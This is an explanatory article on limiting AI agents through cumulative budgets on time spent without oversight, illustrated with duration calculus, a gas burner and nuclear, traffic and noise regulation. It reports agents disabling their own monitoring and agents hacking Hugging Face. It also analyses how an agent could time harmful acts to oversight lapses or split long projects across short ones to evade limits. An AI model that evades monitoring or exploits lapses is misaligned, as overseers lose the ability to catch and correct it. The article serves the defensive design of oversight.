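# Specifying AI behavior through cumulative time and duration constraints

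## What a cumulative time constraint is

A cumulative time constraint limits the total time a system spends in some condition. An example is "oversight is off for at most six minutes per session," applied to an AI agent, which is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task one action after another. Oversight is whatever lets people or other software watch the agent and step in. A single switch-off, however short, would break the requirement "oversight is never switched off." The six-minute requirement allows switch-offs up to a total length, so checking it requires measuring each one and adding up the times.

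A cumulative constraint limits the total amount of time, or of something else the agent uses up, such as money. It differs from an event property, which is a requirement about whether, when or in what order single events happen. "Oversight is never switched off", "the agent asks for approval before it deletes a file" and "oversight comes back on within five minutes of going off" are all event properties. The total that a cumulative constraint allows is its budget. A budget above zero makes sense where some time in the unwanted condition is unavoidable, perhaps because the oversight software has to restart after an update, and where a little of it does no harm.

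### Trace, state and accumulated duration

Checking either sort of requirement depends on a trace, which is a record over time of what a system did and what state it was in. A state here is a condition that is true or false at each moment, such as "oversight is off".

The standard mathematical treatment comes from duration calculus, which is a temporal logic: a formal language for statements about how things change over time, with operators such as "always" and "until", in which each formula is true or false of a given trace. The computer scientists Hansen and Zhou, in *Duration Calculus* (1997), model a state P as a function of time that takes the value 1 while the condition holds and 0 while it does not. The accumulated duration of P over the interval from b to e is then the integral

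$$\int_b^e P(t)\,dt$$

Since P is always 0 or 1, the area under its graph equals the total width of the stretches where it is 1, however many there are and wherever they fall in the interval. Hansen and Zhou require P to change value only finitely many times in any finite interval, so that the integral exists. Any log that a computer can write meets this condition. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey of formal treatments of time, links it to the "non-Zeno" requirement, which rules out systems that do infinitely many things in a finite time.

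Software agents usually leave a list of steps rather than a continuous curve. If the state has the value P<sub>k</sub> at step k, its accumulated duration over steps m to n is the sum

$$\sum_{k=m}^{n} P_k$$

which is just a count of the steps at which the condition was true. Where all steps last equally long, multiplying the count by the length of a step turns it back into time. An agent's steps rarely do: one action may take a second and the next ten minutes, so a limit in steps and a limit in minutes are different limits.

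Hansen and Zhou define the duration of a state in an interval as the total time the state is present, whether or not that time is continuous. *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (2010) describes duration as the length of the period during which the system remains in the state, which a reader could easily take to mean one unbroken stay.

A state also needs a sharp boundary, and oversight does not always have an obvious one. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that monitors agents for unwanted behavior. Requests from outside software to the company's models fall into three groups. For some, the system monitors the conversation and can block it from continuing. For others, it monitors the conversation and can send alerts, but does not stop the conversation automatically. The system does not cover requests through an older interface, although other safety checks still apply to them.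 Suppose an agent spends seven minutes of a session outside the system and another twenty under alerts alone. Oversight was off for either seven or twenty-seven minutes, depending on whether "on" includes the power to stop the agent.

Defining a condition by combining simpler ones settles such questions. Hansen and Zhou do this for a gas burner, where "gas is leaking" means that gas is flowing and no flame is burning. Similarly, "oversight is off" could mean that the system is not watching or cannot stop the agent. Once the definition is fixed, each moment of the trace gets a 0 or a 1, and these values can be summed.

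### An hour with three lapses

In a 60-minute agent session, oversight might be off during minutes 10–12, 25–26 and 40–44, and on for the rest. Each unbroken period with oversight off is a lapse.

| Oversight off (minutes on the session clock) | Length of the lapse | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 25–26 | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| 40–44 | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |

The figures in the left-hand column are clock readings, so the lapse from 10 to 12 lasts two minutes. (Anyone who took them for the labels of whole minutes, and counted both the first and the last, would arrive at a total of ten.)

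Two rules give different results on this trace. The rule on single lapses requires oversight to be back on within five minutes of going off, and the session passes because its longest lapse is four minutes. The cumulative rule allows a total of six minutes without oversight per session, and the session fails because its lapses add up to seven.

Suppose a monitor, a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports whether a constraint holds, had been following the session. The monitor is separate from the oversight whose lapses it may be counting, and it has to keep running while that oversight is off. At minute 43 the agent has used exactly six minutes, and a moment later it breaks the limit. The lapse in progress is only three minutes old at that point, so a monitor for the five-minute rule, which times each lapse separately, would have nothing to report. The session total never goes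 down, so good behavior in the last sixteen minutes cannot undo the breach.

The five-minute rule puts almost no limit on the total time without oversight. If an agent's oversight is repeatedly off for 4 minutes and 59 seconds and then on for one second, the agent satisfies the rule but runs without oversight for 59 minutes and 48 seconds of each hour. The six-minute total has a much smaller gap, in that it allows a single lapse of five and a half minutes, which the five-minute rule forbids. Someone who wants to limit both long lapses and frequent ones has to impose both limits or set the total at five minutes or less.

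Hansen and Zhou point out that accumulated durations can express the distance in time between two events, but distances cannot express accumulated durations. A stretch of time lies within a single lapse when the accumulated duration of "oversight is off" over that stretch equals its whole length, so the five-minute rule means that no stretch longer than five minutes has this property. A rule that refers only to the gap between one switch and the next gives no way to add up lapses that come at random and in any number.

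Even "oversight is never switched off" can almost be written as a cumulative constraint, with a budget of zero. The exception is a switch-off that lasts a single instant, which adds nothing to the integral and so does not violate the constraint. This hardly matters for a running process, but if one instant is enough to do something irreversible, the event property is the right one to use.

### What adds up when an AI agent runs

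Cumulative constraints on AI agents can be grouped into three types by what accumulates: time with oversight off, exposure to risky states, and use of resources.

Lapses in oversight happen in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during routine coding work, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). A cumulative total is good at catching lapses that recur, but applying a time limit requires knowing how long they lasted. Both news reports count incidents instead, and several cases could add up to seconds or to weeks.

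Exposure to risky states covers situations that are dangerous to be in for long, regardless of who is watching. A coding agent may have write access to a live customer database for only some of its steps. A warehouse robot may spend part of its shift within a metre of people. Most steps in such states do no harm, but each carries some chance of an accident, so the constraint limits how many of them the agent can take.

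The number of such steps depends partly on the agent's policy, the rule that selects its next action based on what it has observed so far. In current agents, the policy is a trained neural network. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and has its policy adjusted so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. If the reward counts only finished tasks, the training doesn't favor a short stay in a risky state over a long one, so developers have to add the limit to the training separately.

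A constraint on resource use limits a total amount, such as money spent, calls to an outside service, or processor time. Each step k adds the amount it used, a<sub>k</sub>, instead of 0 or 1 as before, and the total is the sum of the a<sub>k</sub>. Examples are "at most 20 dollars in any hour" and "at most 1,000 calls per session."

The attack that OpenAI agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why someone might want a cumulative time constraint. The findings in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) include the combination of a powerful agent, plenty of time and money, and a task that the agent could not solve. A cap on either time or money would eventually have ended the agent's attempt at the task, but a generous cap might not have ended it before the attack.

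### The gas burner

Researchers first formalized the idea around 1990, using a gas burner as the example. They were working on ProCoS, a European project on "provably correct systems", and wanted to prove mathematically that safety-critical computer systems meet their requirements. Hansen and Zhou credit the example to a 1990 study by E. V. Sørensen, an expert in the safety analysis of engineering systems, and two colleagues.

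The burner switches back and forth between heating and idling. When it starts to heat, gas flows for a moment before it ignites. When the flame fails, gas keeps flowing until the controller detects the failure and closes the valve. Some unburned gas escapes in both cases, so no working burner could meet the requirement "gas never leaks." But small leaks are harmless. Zhiming Liu, who joined the Danish team in 1991, recalls Sørensen's reasoning that the system counts as safe as long as the concentration of gas in the room stays below a critical threshold. Liu's memoir appears in *FACS FACTS Issue 2025-2* (2025), the newsletter of BCS-FACS, a British group for formal methods.

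Sørensen turned this into a requirement about time. In any interval of at least one minute, gas may leak for no more than one twentieth of the interval. That comes to three seconds in a minute and three minutes in an hour. Without the one-minute minimum, as Hansen and Zhou note, the burner would break the rule the instant a leak began, because the rule would also apply to intervals short enough to contain only the leak.

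The burner's limit applies to every interval of a minute or more, whenever it starts, while the six-minute limit applies once per session. Under the burner's limit, the 60-minute agent session would break the rule if the lapse at minute 10 lasted more than three seconds, because by then the preceding minute would already contain all the time off allowed.

The requirement made an impression on Zhou Chaochen, a logician on the project. Michael Hansen sat next to Zhou when Sørensen presented the case at a workshop in Viborg, Denmark, in December 1990. In *Experiences from the European ProCoS Projects* (2026), by Bowen, Fränzle and colleagues, Hansen remembers Zhou whispering that requirements are properties of intervals and that the duration of a state is important. In the same article, Dines Bjørner, who coordinated the project at the time, instead remembers Sørensen's talk as being about spikes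 in electric switching circuits. The formal methods then in use could express the time between two events, but they had no direct way to express the total leak time in an interval when the leaks came at random.

The result was duration calculus, which Zhou, Hoare and Ravn introduced in *A Calculus of Durations* (1991). An engineer can use it to write the one-twentieth requirement as a short formula and prove that a particular design satisfies it.

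The computer scientist Leslie Lamport did not think that time was the natural thing to limit. In *Hybrid Systems in TLA+*, he solved the same problem in his own specification language and described the rules about how long gas could flow without a flame as ad hoc. Their purpose was obviously to prevent a dangerous build-up of unburned gas, so he wrote a higher-level requirement about the concentration itself. The one-twentieth rule limits the concentration indirectly. Hansen and Zhou state the assumption behind it, that the ventilation needed for normal combustion clears the gas fast enough when leaks stay within that proportion. In a room with poorer ventilation, a burner could obey the rule for hours while gas built up.

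## Deciding whether accumulated time is the right thing to limit

The burner's one-twentieth rule limits leak time as a stand-in for gas concentration. With an AI agent, there is often no comparable quantity to measure, but the chance that something goes wrong and nobody steps in grows while oversight is off. Under some conditions, that chance depends only on the total time without oversight, and a cumulative constraint is then the right tool.

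### Why only the total may matter

Suppose that harm arrives at a constant rate λ per unprotected hour, meaning an hour with oversight off. In a very short slice of that time, of length h, the chance of harm is about λh and the chance of escaping it is 1 − λh. A total of D unprotected hours contains D/h slices. If what happens in one slice has no bearing on the others, the chance of escaping harm in all of them is 1 − λh multiplied by itself D/h times. As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−λD), so the chance of at least one harm is

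$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda D}$$

The number of lapses does not appear in the formula. The example session has lapses of 2, 1 and 4 minutes. Multiplying the three chances of escape adds the exponents, which gives the same result as one lapse of seven minutes.

As an illustration, let λ be 0.01, or one harm per hundred unprotected hours on average. (The figure is invented. A real one would have to come from tests or incident records.)

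| Total time with oversight off | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 1.0% |
| 10 hours | 9.5% |
| 100 hours | 63% |

While the chance is small it nearly equals λD, so halving the time halves the risk.

In the example session, the five-minute rule allows a risk of about 1% per hour by this measure, because it permits almost continuous time off. The six-minute total limits the risk to 0.1% per session, however the lapses are distributed. But that limit applies to each session separately. An operator who runs a thousand sessions and uses the full six minutes in each accumulates 100 unprotected hours and has a 63% chance of harm in at least one session.

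### What the formula takes for granted

A constant rate is the least realistic assumption. A coding agent that is reading documentation has little chance of doing damage in a given minute, and one with write access to a live database has much more. If the rates are 0.001 and 0.1 per hour, six unprotected minutes carry a risk of 0.01% in the first case and 1% in the second. The formula survives if each moment counts in proportion to its own rate λ(t):

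$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_b^e \lambda(t)\,P(t)\,dt\right)$$

As before, P(t) is 1 while oversight is off and 0 otherwise. The limit should then apply to a weighted total. A cruder fix is to count only the minutes when oversight is off and the agent has write access.

Weights of this kind don't help when the danger depends on how long the current lapse in oversight has lasted. Suppose an agent's mistake takes ten minutes to spread from a test copy to the live system, and oversight would catch it at any point on the way. Any number of four-minute lapses is then harmless, but one fifteen-minute lapse could let the mistake reach the live system, so the limit should be on the length of each lapse rather than on the total.

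The danger can also lie in the switching. Among the adverse effects of testing a reactor's safety equipment, the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes mistakes in restoring the equipment afterwards and disturbances that the test itself sets off. Oversight software could similarly restart with the wrong settings. If each of n switch-offs carries its own chance p of harm, the overall chance becomes

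$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = 1 - (1-p)^n e^{-\lambda D}$$

If p is one in ten thousand and λ is 0.01, a single six-minute lapse carries a risk of 0.11%. Splitting the same six minutes into 360 one-second lapses raises the risk to 3.6%, nearly all of it from switching, so the number of lapses needs a limit too.

Independence can fail in a fairly benign way. For example, nine out of ten versions of an agent might never do harm, while the tenth does harm at a rate of 0.1 per unprotected hour, and nobody knows which version is running. The average rate is still 0.01 per hour, but the chance of at least one harm over 100 hours is 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if harms were independent. If the harmful version is running, there will be about ten harms. The chance of harm still depends only on the total time, so a cumulative constraint is still justified, but a budget calculated from the average rate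 may be badly off.

Overlapping lapses are more serious. An agent might work under two safeguards, a program that can block its actions and a person who approves the risky ones. Suppose the agent attempts something harmful once an hour and each safeguard independently misses one attempt in a hundred. If each safeguard is off for six minutes at a different time, one is always running, and the added risk is about 0.2%. If both are off during the same six minutes, the risk is 9.5%, almost fifty times as much, even though each safeguard has used the same amount of its budget. The specification therefore has to treat "both safeguards are off" as a separate state, with a much smaller budget or none.

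The formula also leaves out how large the harm is and whether it lasts. If an unprotected agent leaks customer records at a steady pace, the total time measures the damage well. If the harm clears, like gas in a ventilated room, a total that never goes down is stricter than it needs to be. A company that can absorb ten wrong refunds but not a thousand has to account for that limit when it sets the budget.

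### Acts that need no time, and agents that choose their moment

Deleting the only backup of a database takes about a second. The formula covers instantaneous harms like this as long as they arrive at random, but a time limit only makes the deletion less likely, since any budget above zero still allows it. For damage that nobody can repair, the tolerable chance may be so low that the budget is shorter than any real lapse. With a tolerable chance of one in a million and a λ of 0.01 per hour, the budget is about a third of a second. Forbidding the act is simpler, and withholding the permission it needs is better still.

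A harder problem arises if the agent can choose when to act. A constant λ describes accidents reasonably well, because they happen whether or not anyone is watching. But an agent that pursued something its overseers would stop, and could tell when oversight was off, would have a reason to wait for a lapse and then act immediately. Let q be the chance that the agent is like this, and suppose the act takes two seconds. The chance of harm is then q if any lapse lasts at least two seconds, and zero otherwise. Cutting the budget from an hour to six minutes doesn't reduce that chance, because six minutes still allows a two-second lapse.

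The same possibility undermines any estimate of λ. A developer can count no harmful acts in thousands of hours of oversight, but that record is weak evidence of what the agent does in the hours the formula covers.

Time limits still help somewhat here, because some harmful projects take a long time. Copying a very large file or working through a company's network may take an hour. Under the five-minute rule, an agent that can save its progress could do that hour's work in pieces of 4 minutes and 59 seconds. A six-minute total would stop it a tenth of the way through. A cumulative constraint therefore works better against a patient agent than a limit on single lapses, but neither prevents a harmful act that takes two seconds.

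One reply is to treat lapses in oversight differently according to their cause. A limit on total duration makes sense for outages in which the agent plays no part, such as a restart or a network failure, because their timing is unrelated to the agent's plans. Lapses that the agent causes call for a prohibition, so that switching oversight off for ten seconds is as much a breach as switching it off for ten minutes.

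The prohibition suits the lapses that OpenAI reported in October 2026, when agents weakened their own monitoring. Applying it requires knowing only that an agent did this, while applying a duration limit would also require knowing how long each lapse lasted, which the news reports do not give.

That fact can be hard to establish. An agent might start a job that uses up all the memory on a shared machine and crashes the monitor. Whether the agent caused that lapse depends on how far back one traces the causes. Intent is even harder to determine. The Korea Times reported that OpenAI was still trying to find out whether its models had been overzealous in following instructions or were particularly prone to evading monitoring. A prohibition can avoid the question of intent by naming the actions it covers, such as any change to the monitoring settings. The crash would then fall outside the prohibition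 and count as an outage.

The reply also leaves open the case of an agent that exploits an outage it did not cause. If the oversight software restarts at two o'clock every night, an agent could save a forbidden act for then. It would break no rule against switching oversight off, and the restart would fit easily within the budget. To narrow this gap, a specification can limit what the agent may do during the outage, by pausing it or withdrawing its more dangerous permissions until oversight returns. The unprotected time then shrinks to the seconds it takes to pause the agent. Pausing interrupts work, however, and can be unsafe, for example when a robot is holding a load over someone's head.

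Duration still matters after an agent has broken a prohibition. Somebody has to restore oversight, preferably by a deadline, and the length of the lapse determines how much of the agent's work needs checking.

### How regulators limit time in danger

Engineers and regulators faced the same choice long before there were AI agents. A nuclear plant with a safety system out of service is like an agent with oversight turned off, because nothing will necessarily go wrong, but there is less protection if something does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives US plants a fixed time to repair such a system, known as the completion time or, in older documents, the allowed outage time. In an example from the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a plant with one subsystem out of service has seven days to restore it. If it doesn't, the operator has to take the reactor through two stages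 of shutdown, the first within 6 hours and the second within 36.

Plants may also apply to join a program that allows a longer time, up to 30 days, if a calculation of the plant's current risk supports it. The NRC had approved 65 of 71 applications for individual reactor units by the end of September 2025, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The operator has to redo the calculation when other equipment goes out of service. If the new time is shorter than the time already used, the shutdown deadlines start to run. Plants get no extension under the program when a system can no longer do its job at all, for instance because both of its redundant halves are out.

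The seven days apply to a single outage, which makes them an event property. The accumulation is in the risk calculation. Analysts estimate how often the reactor core would suffer damage with the equipment out (R<sub>1</sub>, per year) and with it working (R<sub>0</sub>), and multiply the difference by the length d of the outage:

$$\text{added risk} = (R_1 - R_0)\times d$$

This is the small-number form of the exposure formula, rate times time. In the 2011 guide, the NRC counts an added probability of core damage below 1.0×10⁻⁶ per outage as small. For a one-time extension, it accepts up to ten times as much if the plant takes effective measures to reduce the risk. If an outage raises the frequency of core damage by 5×10⁻⁵ per year, seven days add 9.6×10⁻⁷, just under the guideline, and thirty days add 4.1×10⁻⁶. The NRC has since updated the guide as *Regulatory Guide 1.177, Revision 2*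 (2021).

Plants usually face no limit on how often they can enter such a condition. Four seven-day outages would each pass at that rate, but together they add 3.8×10⁻⁶ in a year. A separate yearly measure captures this by multiplying the frequency of outages by their average length. A rule for agents that copies only the seven-day deadline will leave out this yearly total.

The NRC argues that its results are fairly insensitive to errors in its assumptions, because a longer outage only exposes the plant to the same type of risk for longer. That is reasonable for machinery such as pumps, but it may not hold for an agent, which might wait to fail until its backup is out of service.

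The guide treats independence more carefully. Longer permitted outages make it more likely that two of them overlap, and the agency warns that the risk during an overlap can be large even when the effect on the yearly average is small. When a component is out because it failed, analysts allow for the possibility that the same cause has also broken its duplicate. They make no such allowance when the component is out for planned maintenance. The same distinction is useful for agents, because finding that an agent has disabled one safeguard is a reason to check the others, while a scheduled restart is not.

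The US limits on looking away from the road are simpler. In 2013, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued voluntary guidelines for electronic devices in cars. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's summary, no task should take a driver's eyes off the road for more than two seconds at a time or twelve seconds in total. The guidelines also recommend disabling some functions, including typing text messages, unless the car is in park. NHTSA evidently saw a use for a prohibition, a limit on each glance and a cumulative limit in the same guidelines.

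The two-second limit makes sense only if danger grows during a glance. If the danger per second were constant, one twelve-second glance would be as safe as six two-second glances. Radio World reports that the 12-second total came from tuning a radio, which NHTSA took as its reference task and for which new research had suggested 12 seconds as the best value. The total therefore reflects a distraction that people already accepted, not an estimate of how many crashes each second causes. NHTSA (2013) lists among the objections it received that the agency had not shown tasks above 12 seconds to be less safe. The limit also applies to each task separately, so a driver who performs ten tasks on a trip may look away for a total of two minutes.

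Manufacturers apply these limits by testing each task beforehand rather than by timing drivers on the road. If a task fails, NHTSA recommends making it inaccessible while the car is moving under the driver's control. A developer could treat an agent's tasks the same way, by measuring in trials how much unprotected time each one needs and refusing those that need too much. This would catch a badly designed task, but not an agent that behaves differently in use than in the trials.

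Noise rules come closest to a weighted total. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) gives each sound level a reference duration: 8 hours at 90 decibels, 4 hours at 95, 2 hours at 100. In OSHA's *Noise Exposure Computation*, the daily dose in percent is

$$D = 100\left(\frac{C_1}{T_1} + \frac{C_2}{T_2} + \dots + \frac{C_n}{T_n}\right)$$

where C<sub>i</sub> is the time a worker spends at a given level and T<sub>i</sub> is the reference duration for that level. (The D here is a percentage, not the hours D of the exposure formula.) Four hours at 90 decibels and two at 95 use up 50% each, so the worker has reached 100%.

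This calculation assumes that loudness and time trade off at a fixed rate, that the order of the exposures makes no difference, and that the count can start again each working day. The first assumption is open to dispute. *Allowable Exposure Time*, published by AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists, compares OSHA's limits with those recommended by NIOSH, the federal research institute for occupational safety. OSHA halves the permitted time for every 5 extra decibels, while NIOSH halves it for every 3 and starts from a lower level. At 100 decibels, OSHA permits two hours and NIOSH recommends no more than fifteen minutes, so two expert bodies differ by a factor of eight on the same hazard. The weights for an AI agent's risky states rest on much less experience than these noise limits do.

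The US noise rule for construction sites limits accumulated exposure and separately limits very loud single sounds. In the rule's worked example, which J. J. Keller's *Occupational noise exposure* reproduces, a worker spends a quarter of an hour at 110 decibels, half an hour at 100 and an hour and a half at 90. Each period is divided by the time allowed at that level, and the fractions add up to 0.938, which is within the limit of 1. The rule also caps the peak of any impact noise at 140 decibels, regardless of the day's dose.

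Under the general workplace rule in the eCFR, the official online collection of US federal regulations, noise counts as continuous if its peaks come a second or less apart. A similar clause for agents would also be useful. It would treat two lapses in oversight as one if oversight came back for only a second between them. The agent that alternated 4 minutes and 59 seconds off with one second on would then break the five-minute rule.

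### Questions for sorting a requirement

Someone with a particular requirement in hand can work out what kind of limit it needs by asking the following:

1. Could a single act in this state do damage that nobody can repair? If so, forbid the act and withhold the permission it needs. "Never delete the last backup" is an event property, and no budget of minutes can replace it.
2. Can the agent bring the state about? If so, forbid it to, and keep a duration limit for the occasions on which it plays no part. A requirement about oversight being off will usually need both.
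3. Can the agent tell when it is in the state, and could it gain by waiting for it? A time limit is then weak protection, and the agent should lose its more dangerous permissions for as long as the state lasts.
4. Does the danger grow the longer one stretch continues, or does each entry into the state carry a risk of its own? Growing danger calls for a limit on single stretches, and risky entries call for a limit on their number. Either can stand alongside a total.
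5. Is some time in the state unavoidable, with harm arriving at a roughly steady rate or at rates that someone can estimate? This is the proper use of a cumulative constraint, with weights if the rates differ. A warehouse robot that has to work near people for part of its shift is a good candidate, provided that its emergency stop is never out of service at the same time.

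## Choosing the form of the limit and its number

After deciding on a cumulative constraint, a designer still has to choose the interval over which the time adds up, such as one session or, for the gas burner, any period of a minute or more. Two limits with the same number can allow very different behavior, so the designer needs to choose the form before the number.

### The forms, applied to one session

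In the table, U(b, e) is the accumulated duration of "oversight is off" from time b to time e. For a resource, it would be the amount used in that time. The right-hand column applies each form to the 60-minute session with lapses at minutes 10–12, 25–26 and 40–44.

| Form | Rule | Example session |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single lapse | e − b ≤ L whenever oversight is off all the way from b to e | 4 minutes |
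| Total per session | U(0, T) ≤ B, where the session lasts from 0 to T | 7 minutes |
| Total in any sliding window | U(t − W, t) ≤ B at every time t | 5 minutes, if W is 30 minutes |
| Share of elapsed time | U(b, e) ≤ ρ(e − b) for every interval at least m long | 11.7% of the whole session |
| Burst allowance plus steady rate | U(b, e) ≤ K + r(e − b) for every interval | K has to be at least 3.6 minutes, if r is 6 minutes per hour |
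| Exposure weighted by severity | c<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub> ≤ B | depends on the weights |

The longest single lapse is an event property, but it belongs in the list because a specification often needs it alongside a total.

A sliding window is an interval of fixed length that ends now, so old usage drops out of it continuously. When the last lapse ends at minute 44, a 30-minute window goes back to minute 14. It includes the second and third lapses, which total five minutes, but not the first. No other 30-minute window includes more lapse time. The session therefore meets a limit of six minutes in any half hour but violates a limit of six minutes per session.

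In the weighted form, U<sub>i</sub> is the time spent at severity i and c<sub>i</sub> is the weight of each minute at that severity. If the agent had write access to a live database only during the last lapse, and each minute of that lapse counted as ten, the session's exposure would be 2 + 1 + 40 = 43 weighted minutes.

### Harm that clears and harm that stays

A sliding window suits harm that disperses. Gas that leaked yesterday has left a ventilated room, so it need not be added to today's leak. The window should be about as long as the harm takes to clear. If it is much shorter, the limit leaves out gas that is still in the room. An agent that floods another company's server with requests does similar damage, because the server catches up once the requests stop.

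If a harm is permanent, as when customer records leak, a limit per time window lets the harm accumulate. An agent that runs all year under a limit of six minutes in any hour can spend 876 hours without oversight. At the invented rate used earlier, one harm per hundred unprotected hours, almost nine harms would be expected. Permanent harms therefore call for a lifetime total, which runs for as long as the agent is in use and never resets.

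A limit on the total per session fits harm that ends with the session, such as clutter in a temporary workspace that the operator wipes afterwards. For any other harm, the limit's strictness depends on how long sessions are, because the total resets to zero with each new session.

An author can use two windows at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a running account of the lasting damage that groups of AI agents can do, and notes that short windows limit bursts while longer ones limit sustained campaigns. A spending rule might allow $20 in any hour and $100 in any week. The hourly limit would catch an agent stuck in a loop, and the weekly limit would catch one that spends steadily on something useless.

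### Why a share needs a minimum interval

A limit set as a share of time scales with the length of the job. Ten percent is 6 minutes of a one-hour job and 48 minutes of an eight-hour job.

As with the gas burner, the rule needs the minimum length m, because otherwise any lapse at all would break it.

Measuring the share only from the start of the session does not avoid the problem. In the example session, the share is zero until minute 10, climbs to 16.7% by minute 12, falls to 7.5% by minute 40, jumps to 15.9% at minute 44, and ends at 11.7%. Under a 10% limit, a lapse that starts at minute 10 breaks the rule after about 67 seconds, while a first lapse starting at minute 50 could last five and a half minutes. The permitted lapse keeps growing for as long as oversight is unbroken, so after 100 hours the same limit would allow 11 hours without any oversight. A session over the limit can also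 bring its share back down by running longer with oversight on. Ten more minutes would bring the example to exactly 10%.

Applying the share to every interval of at least m removes these problems, and the longest lapse the rule allows is then ρm. Authors can therefore choose m from the longest lapse they need to allow. If the oversight software needs up to three minutes to restart and the share is 10%, m has to be at least 30 minutes. At the same share, setting m to a week would allow a single lapse of almost 17 hours. In the burner example, a lapse of three seconds and a share of one twentieth give an m of one minute.

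This form is slightly stricter than a sliding window with the same numbers. Suppose the burner has two three-second leaks, the second starting exactly a minute after the first started. No 60-second window contains more than three seconds of leaking. But the 63 seconds from the start of the first leak to the end of the second contain six seconds of leaking, or 9.5%, which breaks the one-twentieth rule.

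### A burst allowance plus a steady rate

The fifth form allows a burst of size K at any time, plus usage at a steady rate r:

$$\int_b^e P(t)\,dt \;\le\; K + r\,(e-b)\quad\text{for every interval from } b \text{ to } e$$

Network engineers keep traffic within such a limit with an algorithm called the token bucket. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes an imaginary bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate. Once the bucket is full, further tokens are lost. Sending a packet, a small unit of data, takes one token. If the bucket holds less than one token, the packet breaks the limit, and the network can delay, drop or mark it.

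In one of the chapter's examples, a bucket holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds. A sender can use all four at once and then has to wait 12 milliseconds for the bucket to refill. If packets come every millisecond instead, each takes one token, and the bucket gains only a third of a token between packets. The first five get through, but the sixth breaks the limit because the bucket holds only two thirds of a token when it arrives.

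The bucket can limit time without oversight if its tokens are minutes. While oversight is off, each minute the bucket loses one minute and gains r minutes. Suppose it holds three minutes and refills at 0.1 minutes per minute, or six minutes an hour. Its contents during the example session would be as follows.

| Session clock | What has just happened | Minutes in the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Oversight on since the start, bucket full | 3.0 |
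| 12:00 | First lapse ends | 1.2 |
| 25:00 | 13 minutes of refilling | 2.5 |
| 26:00 | Second lapse ends | 1.6 |
| 40:00 | 14 minutes of refilling | 3.0 |
| 43:20 | Third lapse still in progress | 0 |

The session breaks the limit at 43 minutes and 20 seconds. With a capacity of 3.6 minutes, the bucket would have run out exactly as the third lapse ended, which is why the table of forms gives that figure.

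The bucket enforces the formula because it holds at most K tokens at the start of any interval, gains at most r times the interval's length, and cannot give out more than the sum of the two. If the bucket starts full, it also runs short only when usage would exceed the formula's limit. No tokens have overflowed since it was last full, so it holds exactly K plus r times the time elapsed since then, minus the usage over that time.

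The formula for network bursts in Tor Project's *Network background* also gives the longest single lapse in oversight. It divides the bucket's capacity by the difference between the sender's full speed and the refill rate. A lapse always drains the bucket at one minute per minute, so the longest lapse is K/(1 − r). For the bucket above, that is 3/0.9 minutes, or 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

The most a bucket allows in any hour is its capacity plus its hourly refill, so the refill rate alone is not the hourly limit. A bucket that holds three minutes and refills at six minutes an hour allows nine minutes in an hour that begins with a full bucket. Someone who wants a limit of six minutes an hour might set both the capacity and the hourly refill to six, which would allow twelve. For a limit of six minutes in any hour, the two have to add up to six, for example three and three.

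This form suits harm that people clear at a steady rate. If reviewers later check everything an agent did without oversight, and can review six minutes of its work per hour, then r is that rate and K is the largest backlog they can accept. The backlog grows and shrinks exactly as the number of missing tokens does. Unused allowance above K is lost, so a month with little unsupervised work does not entitle the agent to a long unsupervised period afterwards.

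Two buckets can run together, one to limit short-term use and one to limit long-term use. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* pairs a bucket that holds 1.5 packets and gains one per millisecond with a bucket that holds six and gains one every five milliseconds. A sender with many packets waiting can send seven in the first 5.5 milliseconds. The second bucket is then nearly empty, so the next packet has to wait until the 10-millisecond mark. After that, the sender can send one packet every five milliseconds.

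### Counters that reset at fixed times

Many quotas use a simpler method, a counter that resets to zero at the start of each hour, day or month. It needs only one stored number, whereas an exact sliding window needs a record of when earlier usage took place.

A limit of six minutes per clock hour would allow oversight to be off from 10:54 to 11:06, because only six of those minutes fall in each hour. The agent would then run for twelve minutes in a row without oversight. Similarly, an agent with a quota of 1,000 calls per hour could make nearly 2,000 in the few seconds around the reset.

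A limit per clock hour allows at most double that amount in any 60-minute interval, because the interval overlaps at most two clock hours. An author who has to count by clock hour can therefore halve the limit. Three minutes per clock hour guarantees no more than six in any 60 minutes. The drawback is that a single four-minute lapse in oversight at 10:30 breaks the rule, even if there are no other lapses that day.

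A fixed reset does no harm when the thing being protected resets at the same time. For example, a company that budgets a new sum for AI agents every month can use a monthly counter, because it wants to limit the monthly total. But the danger from unsupervised agents does not reset on a fixed schedule.

### Graded limits for different severities

Electrical engineers use a form of limit that allows less total time under worse conditions. IEEE 1547-2018, a standard from the engineering association IEEE for connecting sources such as solar panels and batteries to the power grid, limits how long these sources may push the voltage too high. The limit for each voltage threshold applies to the total time the voltage exceeds it within a one-minute window.

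A complete ban on such spikes would be hard to meet. A fault can cut a neighborhood off from the grid while its solar panels are producing far more power than it uses. According to NREL, a US energy research laboratory, the voltage can then approach twice its normal level, though generally very briefly. The 2003 edition of the standard did not address these spikes.

The figures come from *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses them to demonstrate a formal language for stating requirements about total time.

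| Voltage, as a multiple of the normal peak | Most time allowed in any minute |
|---|---|
| above 1.3 | 16 milliseconds |
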